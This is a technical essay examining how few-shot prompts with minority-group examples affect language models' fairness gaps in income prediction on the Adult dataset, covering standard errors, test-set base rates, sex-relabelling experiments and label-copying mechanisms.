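The best reply to the sceptics is that their comparison assumes plenty of data. The conventional classifiers were trained on records of about 36,000 people with known incomes, but many organisations have only a few dozen such records or none. A language model's training already gives it some information about what managers and shop assistants earn. With no examples, GPT-5 reached 83.3% accuracy on Adult, less than two percentage points below the conventional classifiers. A small charity or a new lender may realistically have to choose between prompting a language model and using no model.

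Results on Adult probably overstate the language models' performance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the dataset in training. Zero-shot accuracy could well be lower on an organisation's own records, which would be new to the models.

Scarce data also makes it hard to tell whether a chosen set of examples has narrowed the equal opportunity gap. In data like Adult, a random sample would need about 2,800 people to include 100 high-earning women, and that is enough data to train an ordinary classifier instead.

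## Whether the effect is larger than chance variation

Replacing the four men in GPT-3.5-turbo's balanced prompt with women narrowed the model's demographic parity gap by only 0.011, or about three predictions. A change that small could be due to which women Hu and colleagues happened to draw as examples, or which people they happened to draw for the test.

### Five draws of examples

Hu and colleagues list the result and random seed (the number that starts a random draw) for each of the five runs in their appendix, so readers can check the standard errors beside the averages. A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with new draws. For five runs, it equals the standard deviation of the runs divided by √5 (about 2.24).

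With eight women in the prompt and a label share of 0.5, the five parity ratios were 0.633, 0.654, 0.725, 0.659 and 0.713. Their standard deviation is 0.0402, so the standard error should be 0.0180, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 5. The paper gives 0.0080, which is the standard deviation divided by 5. Dividing by 5 also reproduces its other standard errors for accuracy and fairness, so all of these standard errors are about 2.2 times too small.

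Here is the comparison again with corrected errors:

| Measure | Balanced | Women only, label share 0.5 | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio | 0.647 | 0.677 | +0.030 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.169 | 0.158 | −0.011 | 0.007 | 1.5 |
| Equalized odds ratio | 0.368 | 0.415 | +0.047 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
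| Equalized odds gap | 0.188 | 0.186 | −0.002 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.733 | +0.002 | 0.007 | 0.2 |

With so few runs, a difference has to reach about 2.7 standard errors to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these differences does. Using the paper's own standard errors, the improvement in the parity ratio would have seemed to be 3.6 standard errors.

The strongest candidate for a difference larger than chance is the prompt of eight high-earning women, whose equalized odds ratio was 0.472, or 2.4 standard errors above the balanced prompt's. But that prompt also changes the label share, and its equalized odds gap was slightly wider than the balanced prompt's. The benefit of adding any examples is much larger than chance variation, since the balanced prompt's parity gap was more than 25 standard errors below the zero-shot gap.

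A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that the effect is zero. The 95% interval for the change in the parity gap runs from a narrowing of 0.030 to a widening of 0.008, so the true benefit could be nearly three times the estimate, or there could be none.

The parity ratio was higher with women-only examples for all five seeds, but for three of them the improvement was less than 0.004. Nearly all of the average gain came from seeds 42 and 55. When the runs are matched by seed, the gain is 1.8 standard errors, still short of the 2.8 needed for this version of the test. Two later experiments in the paper also rely on these favourable seeds. The experiment that swapped labels and sexes started from seed 55, and the random baseline for the clustering-genetic search has the same scores as seed 42.

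The women-only parity gaps also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.016 compared with 0.004 for the balanced prompt. The worst women-only draw had a wider gap than any of the five balanced draws. Picking eight women once and reusing them is therefore riskier than the averages suggest.

### The draw of test people

All five runs used the same 512 test people, so the errors above leave out any luck in who those people were. The women-only prompt selected about 33% of the 256 women and 49% of the 256 men. If the people had been a simple random sample of each sex, the standard error of the gap would be

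√(0.33 × 0.67 / 256 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 256) ≈ 0.043

The standard error is slightly lower here, about 0.037, because the test set was balanced by income. With a standard error of about 0.04, a measured gap of 0.158 is compatible with a true gap from about 0.08 to 0.24. Doubling the test set to about 1,000 people, the size that Tenorio and colleagues used for race, lowers the standard error only to about 0.03.

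*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of interval is valid for large groups and offers a simulation method for small ones. It also calculates when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model gives 90% of people the unfavourable answer, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them get that answer. Small samples are a bigger problem for measures that use only part of each group, such as the equal opportunity gap, which compares only high earners. A random sample of 512 people from Adult would include about 18 high-earning women, which gives the gap a standard error of about 0.12.

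Sampling noise also makes fair models look unfair. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of group differences are biased when they ignore this noise, especially with small groups. The absolute parity gap is a simple example, because errors in either direction count as unfairness. With a standard error of 0.04, a model with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 0.03.

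### Comparing prompts on the same people

The difference between two prompts' gaps is less uncertain than the error of a single gap would imply. If the test happens to include unusually many women with senior jobs, both prompts will select more women, and much of that chance variation cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons whenever practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from a coding test with 164 problems. Pairing reduces the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

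For the two income prompts, the calculation needs four counts that Hu and colleagues do not publish:

- women whom only the balanced prompt selects
- women whom only the women-only prompt selects
- men whom only the balanced prompt selects
- men whom only the women-only prompt selects

If c is the fraction of each sex whose prediction changes, the standard error of the change in the gap is roughly √(2c / 256). The published totals set a minimum for c. With seed 42, for example, the model selected 201 people with the balanced prompt and 245 with the women-only prompt, so at least 44 predictions changed. Over the five seeds, the minimum averages about 24 people, or 5% of the test set. The real number is probably higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

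If 5% of predictions change, the standard error for one pair of prompts is 0.020, and if 10% change, it is 0.028. Averaging over five draws would reduce these figures, but by less than a factor of √5, because every draw used the same test people. Even if exactly three predictions had changed, all narrowing the gap, that would be no more surprising than three coin tosses landing the same way.

### How large a test would need to be

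A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, which requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The selection rates above then imply these approximate test sizes, with equal numbers of women and men:

| Change in the parity gap | Separate people for each prompt | Same people, 10% of predictions change | Same people, 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 37,000 per prompt | 7,800 | 3,900 |
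| 0.01 | 146,000 per prompt | 31,000 | 16,000 |

The software library *evalci* (2026) does similar calculations for comparisons of two models and can account for both models being tested on the same items. Detecting a change in a fairness gap requires more people in the test set than detecting an equally large change in accuracy, because it involves comparing two groups as well as two prompts.

Adult has only about 1,770 high-earning women, so a balanced test set can include at most about 7,100 people, even if none of these women are used as examples. That may be enough to detect a change of 0.02 but is far too few for 0.01. The nationwide ACSIncome data is large enough to detect either change.

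A larger test does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of examples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about prompts in general. Confidence intervals that ignore this variation become more misleading as the test grows. Given how much the five runs varied, detecting a change of 0.01 would take about 20 draws of each prompt. Drawing new examples for every test person, as Bhaila and colleagues did in one of their baselines, would also help.

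### Order and wording

The order of the same eight people in a prompt can change a model's predictions. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on tasks such as sorting news articles and solving mathematics problems. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.023 for replacing them. A shift of 0.020 is about ten predictions in a test of 512. With GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than the choice of examples. These tests did not measure fairness, but they suggest that an experiment on group share should also try each set of examples in several orders.

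Wording also affects accuracy, by amounts that vary widely with the model and the type of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their correct answers. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

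Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, measured how question format affects fairness scores. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about social groups in 22 formats, varying how the answer choices looked and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. Format typically explained more than half of the variation on all four scores. This compares format with repeated runs on the same questions, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary with a different set of questions. The paper also emphasizes that some scores changed sign. In its detailed results for GLM 4.7 Flash, the reversed scores are close to zero, so the format nearly removed a clear bias rather than creating an equally strong one in the opposite direction.

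The most direct evidence on Adult is weaker. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) used one model to rephrase income questions as if people of different races and sexes were asking them, then had a small model, OpenThinker2-7B, answer them. Accuracy ranged from 60% for questions phrased as if by Black women to 75% for those phrased as if by Black men. The accuracies for all four groups are multiples of five percentage points, which may mean that the test was very small.

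Hu and colleagues used the same template for all their prompts, so wording can't explain the difference between the balanced and women-only results. However, a different template could change the size or direction of that difference.

### Does the direction recur?

Supporters of minority-only prompts can reply that a small effect is more credible if it keeps appearing. Hu and colleagues report ten comparisons between a balanced prompt and a women-only prompt with the same label share. The table converts each parity gap into a number of people out of 256:

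| Model, dataset and choice of examples | Balanced | Women only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Adult, random (average of five) | 43 | 40 | −3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Adult | 47 | 40 | −7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Adult | 28 | 37 | +9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Adult, clustering-genetic search, eight examples | 36 | 17 | −19 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Adult, same search, four examples | 42 | 22 | −20 |
| Llama 3 8B, Adult, same search | 28 | 24 | −4 |
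| Llama 3 8B, Adult, same search combined with another | 37 | 1 | −36 |
| Text-davinci-003, credit default | 15 | 1 | −14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, credit default | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| GPT-4-turbo, credit default | 14 | 12 | −2 |

The gap narrowed in nine of the ten comparisons. A split at least this lopsided would happen about 2% of the time if the prompts were equally fair and the comparisons were independent, but the comparisons reuse models and test people, so they are not independent. Five of the nine improvements amount to seven people or fewer, and three of the four larger ones come from examples chosen by search rather than at random. On the credit data, GPT-3.5-turbo's equalized odds gap widened slightly even as its parity gap narrowed.

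The pattern did not hold in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, which covered six tasks with GPT-4o-mini and the Adult race task with four newer models. Switching from the balanced prompt to the minority-only prompt with the same label share narrowed the parity gap in five of these ten cases, widened it in four and left it unchanged in one.

They also ran a close equivalent of the original experiment, with 512 test people balanced by sex and income, but with a different model and 16 examples. The gap widened from 0.035 to 0.068. It widened by 0.037 on random samples of 512 people from Adult, but had narrowed by 0.004 on the full test sets of about 9,000 people.

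## How the make-up of the test set changes the measured gap

In that repeat of the original experiment, Li and colleagues measured a parity gap of 0.035 for the balanced prompt on 512 people balanced by sex and income. On 512 people drawn at random from Adult, the gap was 0.132 with the same model and type of prompt. Most of this difference can be predicted from how common high earners are among women and among men, and how well the model tells high earners from low earners.

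### From error rates to selection rates

A group's base rate, b, is the fraction of its members who really are high earners. In a group of n people, the model correctly selects n × b × T high earners and mistakenly selects n × (1 − b) × F low earners. Dividing the total by n gives the selection rate:

S = b × T + (1 − b) × F

The researcher chooses b when assembling the test set. The true and false positive rates, T and F, depend on the model and the prompt, and they stay the same on average as long as the researcher draws people at random within each combination of sex and income. Changing b therefore changes the selection rates even if the model's prediction for each person stays the same.

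On a balanced test set, b is 0.5 for both sexes, so the parity gap is the mean of the differences in T and F when both favour the same sex. Hu and colleagues' figures for one draw of eight women, half of them high earners, confirm this. The true positive rate was 0.125 higher for men than for women, and the false positive rate was 0.164 higher. The mean of the two differences is 0.1445, the parity gap they report.

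Adult itself is far from balanced. The base rates of high income among its complete records are 0.312 for men and 0.114 for women, according to the counts in *Fairness Constraints* (2015), a paper on training fair classifiers. Because most people of either sex are low earners, differences in false positive rates affect the measured gap much more than differences in true positive rates.

Hu and colleagues also published the rates for a prompt of eight men, half of them high earners. The table shows their results for both prompts, along with what the formula gives at Adult's base rates:

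| | Eight women | Eight men |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women / men | 0.617 / 0.742 | 0.398 / 0.656 |
| False positive rate, women / men | 0.102 / 0.266 | 0.023 / 0.172 |
| Parity gap, balanced test set | 0.145 | 0.203 |
| Parity gap, Adult's base rates | 0.254 | 0.257 |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy, Adult's base rates | 77.9% | 81.9% |

On the balanced test set, the prompt with eight women had a much narrower gap and was more accurate than the prompt with eight men. At Adult's base rates, the two gaps are almost equal and the prompt with eight men is four points more accurate, even though the model's predictions are the same. Using women helped mainly by halving the difference in true positive rates, which affects the gap less when there are few high earners. It also made the model predict high incomes for more low earners, who make up most of Adult.

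The parity ratio is still better with women-only examples, at 0.39 against 0.20. Both prompts come from seed 55, one of the two seeds where women-only examples did better, so the size of these differences may not be typical.

### A gap without any difference in errors

Suppose the base rates are 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.20 for both sexes. The selection rates are:

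- Men: 0.31 × 0.75 + 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.37
- Women: 0.11 × 0.75 + 0.89 × 0.20 = 0.26

The parity gap is 0.11 even though the equalized odds gap is zero. The parity ratio is 0.70, which would fail the four-fifths rule. On a balanced test set, the same model would select 47.5% of each sex and have no gap on any measure.

When the error rates are equal, the formula simplifies to

parity gap = (b(m) − b(w)) × (T − F)

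The last term, T − F, measures how well the model separates high earners from low earners. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random. With these base rates, the perfect model has a parity gap of 0.20 and the random one has none, so on natural data a model can narrow its gap by getting worse at the task.

This matters for small effects like the 0.011 difference between GPT-3.5-turbo's balanced and women-only prompts. On Adult's natural proportions, a prompt that lowered T − F by 0.055 for both sexes would narrow the parity gap by 0.011 without making error rates any more equal between the sexes. On a balanced test set, the gap would not change and accuracy would fall by almost three percentage points, so the researcher would notice that the predictions had become worse.

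In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 with 16 examples had a parity gap of 0.25 but an equalized odds gap of only 0.084 on the test set where men's and women's rates of high income differed by 0.5. Uneven errors can account for at most 0.084 of the parity gap, so at least 0.166 of it, or about two-thirds, came from the difference in base rates.

### The same prompts on both kinds of test set

To test the effect directly, Li and colleagues ran the zero-shot prompt and their eight prompting methods on balanced and random samples of 512 people from Adult, drawing each kind of sample three times. The table shows the gap averaged over the zero-shot prompt and the eight methods. The last column gives the corresponding averages from their main experiment, which used natural test sets of about 9,000 people.

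| Measure | Balanced, 512 | Random, 512 | Natural, about 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, demographic parity | 0.074 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| Sex, equal opportunity | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| Sex, average odds | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.094 |
| Race, demographic parity | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Race, equal opportunity | 0.090 | 0.172 | 0.080 |
| Race, average odds | 0.073 | 0.116 | 0.076 |

For sex, moving from balanced to random samples more than doubled the parity gap but hardly changed the other two measures, as the formula predicts. On a balanced test set, T − F equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Average accuracy was 73.1%, so T − F was about 0.46. Multiplying this by the 0.199 difference in base rates gives an expected increase of 0.092, and the actual increase was 0.088.

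The same calculation works reasonably well for individual prompts:

| Prompt | Gap on balanced samples | Expected increase | Expected gap on random samples | Actual gap on random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.143 | 0.094 | 0.237 | 0.258 |
| Random examples | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| Balanced | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| Women only, label share 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.166 | 0.169 |
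| Women only, label share 1 | 0.043 | 0.097 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

The estimates are rough because they assume that the true and false positive rates differ between the sexes by similar amounts. But they are all within 0.03 of the measured gaps, about as close as samples of this size allow.

### Do balanced tests flatter the prompts?

Li and colleagues conclude that balanced test sets make these methods look fairer than they would be in practice, and that this helps explain the promising results of earlier studies. Combining sex and race, they report that switching to random samples increased the parity gap by 138%, the equal opportunity gap by 50% and the average odds gap by 36%.

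They are right about selection rates, because a lender who read that a prompt had a gap of 0.035 might expect women and men to get loans at nearly the same rate and then find a gap of 0.13 among real applicants.

For sex, all nine prompts had a wider parity gap on the random samples than on the balanced ones. On the other two measures, the gap was wider in nine of 18 comparisons, no more than expected by chance. The increase in the parity gap mostly reflects the incomes of the people in the sample, so these results do not show that balanced tests hide uneven errors.

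Balanced testing also does not fully explain the earlier findings. Hu and colleagues compared all their prompts on the same balanced test set, so a generally lower level of measured bias would not by itself make one prompt look better than another. Li and colleagues cite *DecodingTrust* as another study with balanced test sets, but it also used unequal ones. Li and colleagues' main finding, that conventional methods beat prompting, does not depend on their argument about balanced testing, since they tested both on the same natural data.

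### Eleven high earners

The equal opportunity gap for race almost doubled on random samples, from 0.090 to 0.172, which seems to support Li and colleagues more strongly. The small number of high earners can explain this increase, although a change in base rates can't.

Researchers usually divide the people in Adult into white and non-white, according to Le Quy and colleagues. *Fairness Constraints* reports only 1,001 non-white high earners among the 45,222 complete records, so a random sample of 512 would include about 11 of them. If the smaller group included only Black people, the sample would include about six high earners from that group. A balanced sample of the same size has 128 high earners from the smaller group.

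When a group has 11 high earners, changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by 0.09. If the true positive rate is around 0.7, the equal opportunity gap has a standard error of about 0.14 on a random sample and 0.06 on a balanced one. Because the researchers report absolute gaps, this noise also raises the average measured gap. A true gap of 0.08 would average about 0.13 on random samples and 0.084 on balanced ones.

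The larger natural test sets have the same proportions as the random samples but include about 200 non-white high earners. Their average equal opportunity gap was 0.080, slightly less than on the balanced samples. This suggests that natural proportions did not expose a hidden bias, which should have appeared in the larger sets too.

Eight of the nine prompts had a wider equal opportunity gap for race on random samples, but all nine used the same three samples, so one unusual sample could have widened most of the gaps at once. The significance tests have the same weakness, because the 27 results they pooled for each setting came from only three samples of people.

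Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, examined the problem more generally. They generated all 553 million possible sets of results for 56 people divided by group, true label and prediction. When each group has only one high earner, the equal opportunity difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a perfect score becomes much more likely by chance. (They counted every possible set of results as equally likely, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.)

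They then trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, varying the share of high earners from 1% to 99%. Equal opportunity became unstable when high earners were rare, while demographic parity stayed fairly stable. These samples were designed to give women and men the same base rate, so high earners became rarer in both groups equally. Demographic parity is not stable when the groups' base rates move apart, which is consistent with the parity gap doubling in the 2026 experiment.

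Statistical corrections can remove some of the upward bias in gaps measured on small samples. In a test on Adult, *De-biasing "bias" measurement* found that differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after correction. According to the paper, ordinary bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the people in the test set, is unreliable here because it adds more noise and can exaggerate the differences further.

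### Which prompt comes out ahead

If the make-up of the test set affected every prompt equally, it would not matter for choosing between them. The next table compares the three standard mixes, with the parity gap first and then the equal opportunity gap:

| Test set | Balanced prompt | Minority-only, label share 0.5 | Minority-only, label share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, balanced 512 | 0.035 / 0.039 | 0.068 / 0.065 | 0.043 / 0.047 |
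| Sex, random 512 | 0.132 / 0.060 | 0.169 / 0.086 | 0.165 / 0.031 |
| Sex, natural 9,000 | 0.156 / 0.096 | 0.152 / 0.076 | 0.128 / 0.057 |
| Race, balanced 512 | 0.043 / 0.081 | 0.030 / 0.055 | 0.060 / 0.107 |
| Race, random 512 | 0.104 / 0.067 | 0.111 / 0.159 | 0.114 / 0.201 |
| Race, natural 9,000 | 0.151 / 0.091 | 0.108 / 0.055 | 0.076 / 0.045 |

For sex, the prompts rank in the same order by parity gap on both kinds of small sample, with the balanced prompt first. For race, the balanced prompt moves from second to first. The race ranking reverses completely between the two natural settings. By both measures, the balanced prompt was the fairest on random samples of 512 and the least fair on the larger test sets, while the prompt of high-earning minority examples went from least fair to fairest.

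Those two settings have the same expected proportions, so something else must have caused the reversal, most likely which people the researchers happened to draw for the tests or the prompts. Small natural samples are therefore a poor basis for choosing a prompt, especially for race.

Accuracy rankings changed in a more predictable way. For sex, the clustering-genetic searches for a balanced prompt and for a prompt of high-earning women were the two least accurate methods on the balanced samples, at 67.3% and 70.7%. On the random samples they were the two most accurate, at 82.9% and 84.2%. A tendency to predict low income reduces accuracy when half the people are high earners but improves it when only a quarter are.

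### Choosing a test set

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that researchers should design a comparison between groups around its purpose. A balanced test set is better for testing whether a prompt makes the model's errors more even across groups, because it includes enough high earners from the smaller group to measure their true positive rate, and because any parity gap it shows comes from the model's mistakes.

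A natural test set is better for predicting how many women and men would receive the favourable answer in actual use, and how often that answer would be right. With the prompt of eight women described earlier, 86% of the women the model selected on the balanced test set were high earners, compared with 74% of the men. At Adult's base rates, those figures would be 44% for women and 56% for men. A lender relying on the balanced results would therefore wrongly expect its approvals of women to be more reliable than its approvals of men.

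Researchers can get most of both benefits by measuring T and F on a large balanced sample, then using the formula to calculate selection rates for a natural population. A user whose applicants differ from the people in Adult can substitute their own base rates.

The calculation assumes that, for example, high-earning women among the applicants resemble those in the test data, which may not be true. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with face-verification systems, where the test images may not match the lighting or poses at a real workplace entrance. The calculation also fails for methods such as SMITE, which chooses its examples to suit each batch of test people, because changing the mix of people changes the prompt and may change T and F too.

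A study should report how it sampled the people in its test set. It should also give eight counts for each prompt: the number of people in each of the four combinations of group and income, and the number in each combination that the model selected. Readers can use these counts to calculate accuracy and all four fairness measures, see which group each difference favours, and work out the results for a population with different base rates.

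## Why minority-group examples may narrow the gap and when they cost accuracy

Hu and colleagues do not report those eight counts, but a reader can calculate them from the published scores for one group of experiments. The counts show who gains and who loses when the examples change. In these experiments, they kept the same eight people in the prompt and changed only one field in their records, either sex or income. Changing a single field comes closer to showing a cause than comparing eight women with eight different men, whose jobs and working hours also differ.

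### Changing the sex in the same eight records

The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and a balanced test set of 512 people from Adult. One starting prompt contained eight women and the other eight men, both with a label share of 0.5. The researchers then changed the sex of half or all of the people in each prompt without changing their incomes. The last two columns show how many people the model correctly and incorrectly predicted to be high earners.

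| Examples | Accuracy | Parity gap | Women selected (right / wrong) | Men selected (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.686 | 0.223 | 37 / 2 | 78 / 18 |
| Women, unchanged | 0.748 | 0.145 | 79 / 13 | 95 / 34 |
| Women, half relabelled as men | 0.742 | 0.188 | 73 / 9 | 95 / 35 |
| Women, all relabelled as men | 0.762 | 0.227 | 78 / 6 | 102 / 40 |
| Men, unchanged | 0.715 | 0.203 | 51 / 3 | 84 / 22 |
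| Men, half relabelled as women | 0.717 | 0.191 | 53 / 5 | 85 / 22 |
| Men, all relabelled as women | 0.709 | 0.168 | 55 / 7 | 82 / 23 |

For both sets of people, the gap narrowed steadily as more of the records were labeled "female". Accuracy, however, fell and then rose as more of the women's records were relabeled "male", and rose and then fell as more of the men's were relabeled "female".

Relabelling all the women as men raised accuracy from 0.748 to 0.762, or seven more correct predictions out of 512. The model correctly predicted a high income for a net seven more high-earning men, raising men's true positive rate from 0.742 to 0.797. It also wrongly predicted a high income for a net six more low-earning men, raising their false positive rate from 0.266 to 0.313. Among women, it made this mistake for seven fewer low earners, which cut their false positive rate from 0.102 to 0.047.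 It also missed one more high-earning woman, so women's true positive rate hardly changed. Six of the seven extra correct predictions were about women, so accuracy rose mainly because the model wrongly predicted a high income for fewer of them.

Relabelling all the men in the few-shot examples as women lowered accuracy from 0.715 to 0.709, which is three more wrong predictions. The model predicted high incomes for four more high-earning women and four more low-earning women, so accuracy among women did not change. Their true and false positive rates both rose by 0.031. Among men, the model predicted high incomes for two fewer high earners and one more low earner, which accounts for the three extra errors.

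Neither change in accuracy is large enough to mean much. Relabelling the women corrected 14 predictions and made seven wrong. Even if no other predictions changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence for a change in the gap is stronger, because all 21 changes widened it. But the experiment used only one random draw of eight women and one of eight men, and the seed happened to favour women-only prompts.

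### The word and the person

Taking only the prompts in which all eight records give the same sex, one can separate the effect of the word from the effect of the people. Each cell shows the number of correct predictions out of 512, then how many more men than women the model selected:

| | Records say "female" | Records say "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Women's records | 383 / 37 | 390 / 58 |
| Men's records | 363 / 43 | 366 / 52 |

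Switching the word between "female" and "male" changed the gap by 21 people with the women's records and by nine with the men's, and changed the number of correct predictions by seven and three, respectively. Switching the people while keeping the word the same mainly affected accuracy. The women's records gave 20 or 24 more correct predictions than the men's, depending on the word, but changed the gap by only six people, in opposite directions for the two words.

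Examples from real women's records produced higher accuracy than examples from real men's, 0.748 to 0.715, and relabeling those women as men raised accuracy further. The advantage therefore came from the other details in the women's records. With these records as examples, the model predicted that more than 220 of the 512 people in the test set were high earners, compared with about 165 with the men's records. The true number was 256. Perhaps the high-earning women in this draw had more ordinary jobs than the high-earning men, which made the model more likely to predict high income for everyone. A different draw of eight examples might reverse the result. The advantage also depends on the balanced test set, since the men's examples would be more accurate at Adult's natural base rates.

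All six sex-swapping prompts were more accurate than the zero-shot prompt, but they narrowed the gap by more than 0.02 only when some of the examples were labelled female. The two prompts whose examples were all labelled male had gaps of 0.227 and 0.203, compared with 0.223 for the zero-shot prompt.

### Did "Husband" stay in the relabelled records?

The prompts in these experiments list relationship and sex as separate fields. Hu and colleagues mention changing only sex and income. If they left the relationship field alone, the prompts would have included "relationship is Husband, sex is Female" for some of the relabelled men and "relationship is Wife, sex is Male" for some of the relabelled women.

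These contradictions would be most likely in the high-earning examples, because high earners in Adult tend to be married. An unmarried low earner's record could change sex without any conflict. The relabelled prompts would then differ from the originals in how believable their high earners were, as well as in sex.

Leftover relationship words would probably make the effect of sex look too small, because a "male" record containing "Wife" still partly describes a woman. If more of the men were married, these words might also explain why relabelling the men changed the gap less than relabelling the women did. Anyone repeating the experiment should change the relationship field too, as Bhaila and colleagues do when they invent people for FairICL, and could add a version that changes only the relationship.

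There is some evidence that such traces matter. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack et al. (2026) compared three ways of preparing examples for models that learn from tables instead of text: removing the correlation between sex (or another protected attribute) and the other columns, balancing the groups, and preferring people whose protected attribute is hard to guess from the rest of their record. The third consistently narrowed the gaps with minimal loss of accuracy. Whether it would do the same for a language model is an open question, but it would be easy to test on Adult by choosing examples whose relationship is "Not-in-family" or "Unmarried".

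### Changing the income labels

Hu and colleagues also left everyone's sex unchanged and gave all eight people the same income label. Because the paper uses r_y inconsistently, it is unclear which prompt contains the high earners and which contains the low earners. r_y = 1 means eight low earners in the formula and the description of the experiment, but eight high earners in an appendix table and a figure.

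| Examples | r_y | Accuracy | Parity gap | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5 | 0.748 | 0.145 | 92 | 129 |
| Women | 1 | 0.738 | 0.172 | 82 | 126 |
| Women | 0 | 0.699 | 0.180 | 47 | 93 |
| Men | 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.203 | 54 | 106 |
| Men | 1 | 0.691 | 0.203 | 45 | 97 |
| Men | 0 | 0.654 | 0.160 | 31 | 72 |

If the formula is right, labelling all eight women as high earners cut the number of people selected from 221 to 140, while labelling them all as low earners cut it only to 208. Examples with only high incomes would then have led to far fewer high-income predictions than examples with only low incomes, and the same would be true of the men. The appendix reading puts the results in the expected order. It also agrees with the paper's separate test of eight women who really were high earners (listed as r_y = 1), in which the model selected about 201 people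 on average. So r_y = 0 most likely means eight low earners here, a label share of 0.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the income labels are not the source of the fairness benefit, because changing them reduced the true and false positive rates for both sexes and did not affect the gap consistently. But the labels had the largest effect on how many people got the favourable answer. Labelling all eight women as low earners reduced the number of favourable answers by 81, while changing the sex given in the examples never moved the total by more than nine. With those labels, the number of women who got the favourable answer fell by almost half, and the number of men by just over a quarter.

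### Copying the labels

The simplest explanation for any effect of examples is that models repeat the labels in them. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises two forms of this tendency that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most frequent label in the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to give the last one. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels with random ones hardly reduced accuracy, which suggested that models mostly learn the format of the task from the examples.

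*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) helps reconcile the two findings. In its experiments, whether both answers appeared in the prompt mattered more than whether each label was true. Random labels usually include both answers. Liu instead gave eight examples the same label, then tested six small models on cases where the other label was correct. When the task was to tell dogs from cats, every model's accuracy was 12% or lower. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels gave the wrong answer for the test case and 0% when all eight did.

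GPT-3.5-turbo did not behave like this when its examples were eight women labelled as low earners. It still predicted that 140 people were high earners, about as many as with no examples. Liu's main tests used base models, which have no instruction training, and the income prompt names both possible answers. Chat formatting reduced the problem in one of Liu's instruction-trained models, though the benefit varied between model families. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of skewed labels also varied widely between models and tasks. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) notes that copying alone cannot explain how a model gives a correct answer that appears in none of its examples.

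Copying frequent or recent labels can't explain the effect of changing the sex of the people in the examples, because each of those prompts had four high-income and four low-income labels before and after the change, presumably in the same order.

### Matching people to similar examples

A more promising explanation is that the model copies labels selectively, from the examples that most resemble the person in question. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how this works in three models with three to four billion parameters. The models had to sort sentences into two classes, such as complaints and compliments, with made-up words as labels. The process has three main steps:

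1. At each label in the prompt, certain attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) record the class of the sentence just before it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads compare its class with those records.
3. Those heads copy the labels of the examples that match.

Another set of heads counteracts the influence of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the models became biased towards whichever label came last.

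If income prediction works in a similar way, and the model matches partly on sex, a woman's prediction will depend most on the labels of the women in the prompt. In Adult, 11% of women are high earners, compared with half of the women in a women-only prompt with a label share of 0.5. The same share overstates men's actual rate of 31% by less. Examples like these should therefore raise women's selection rate more than men's. The method of Cherepanova and colleagues, which sets separate label shares for each sex, relies on a similar idea.

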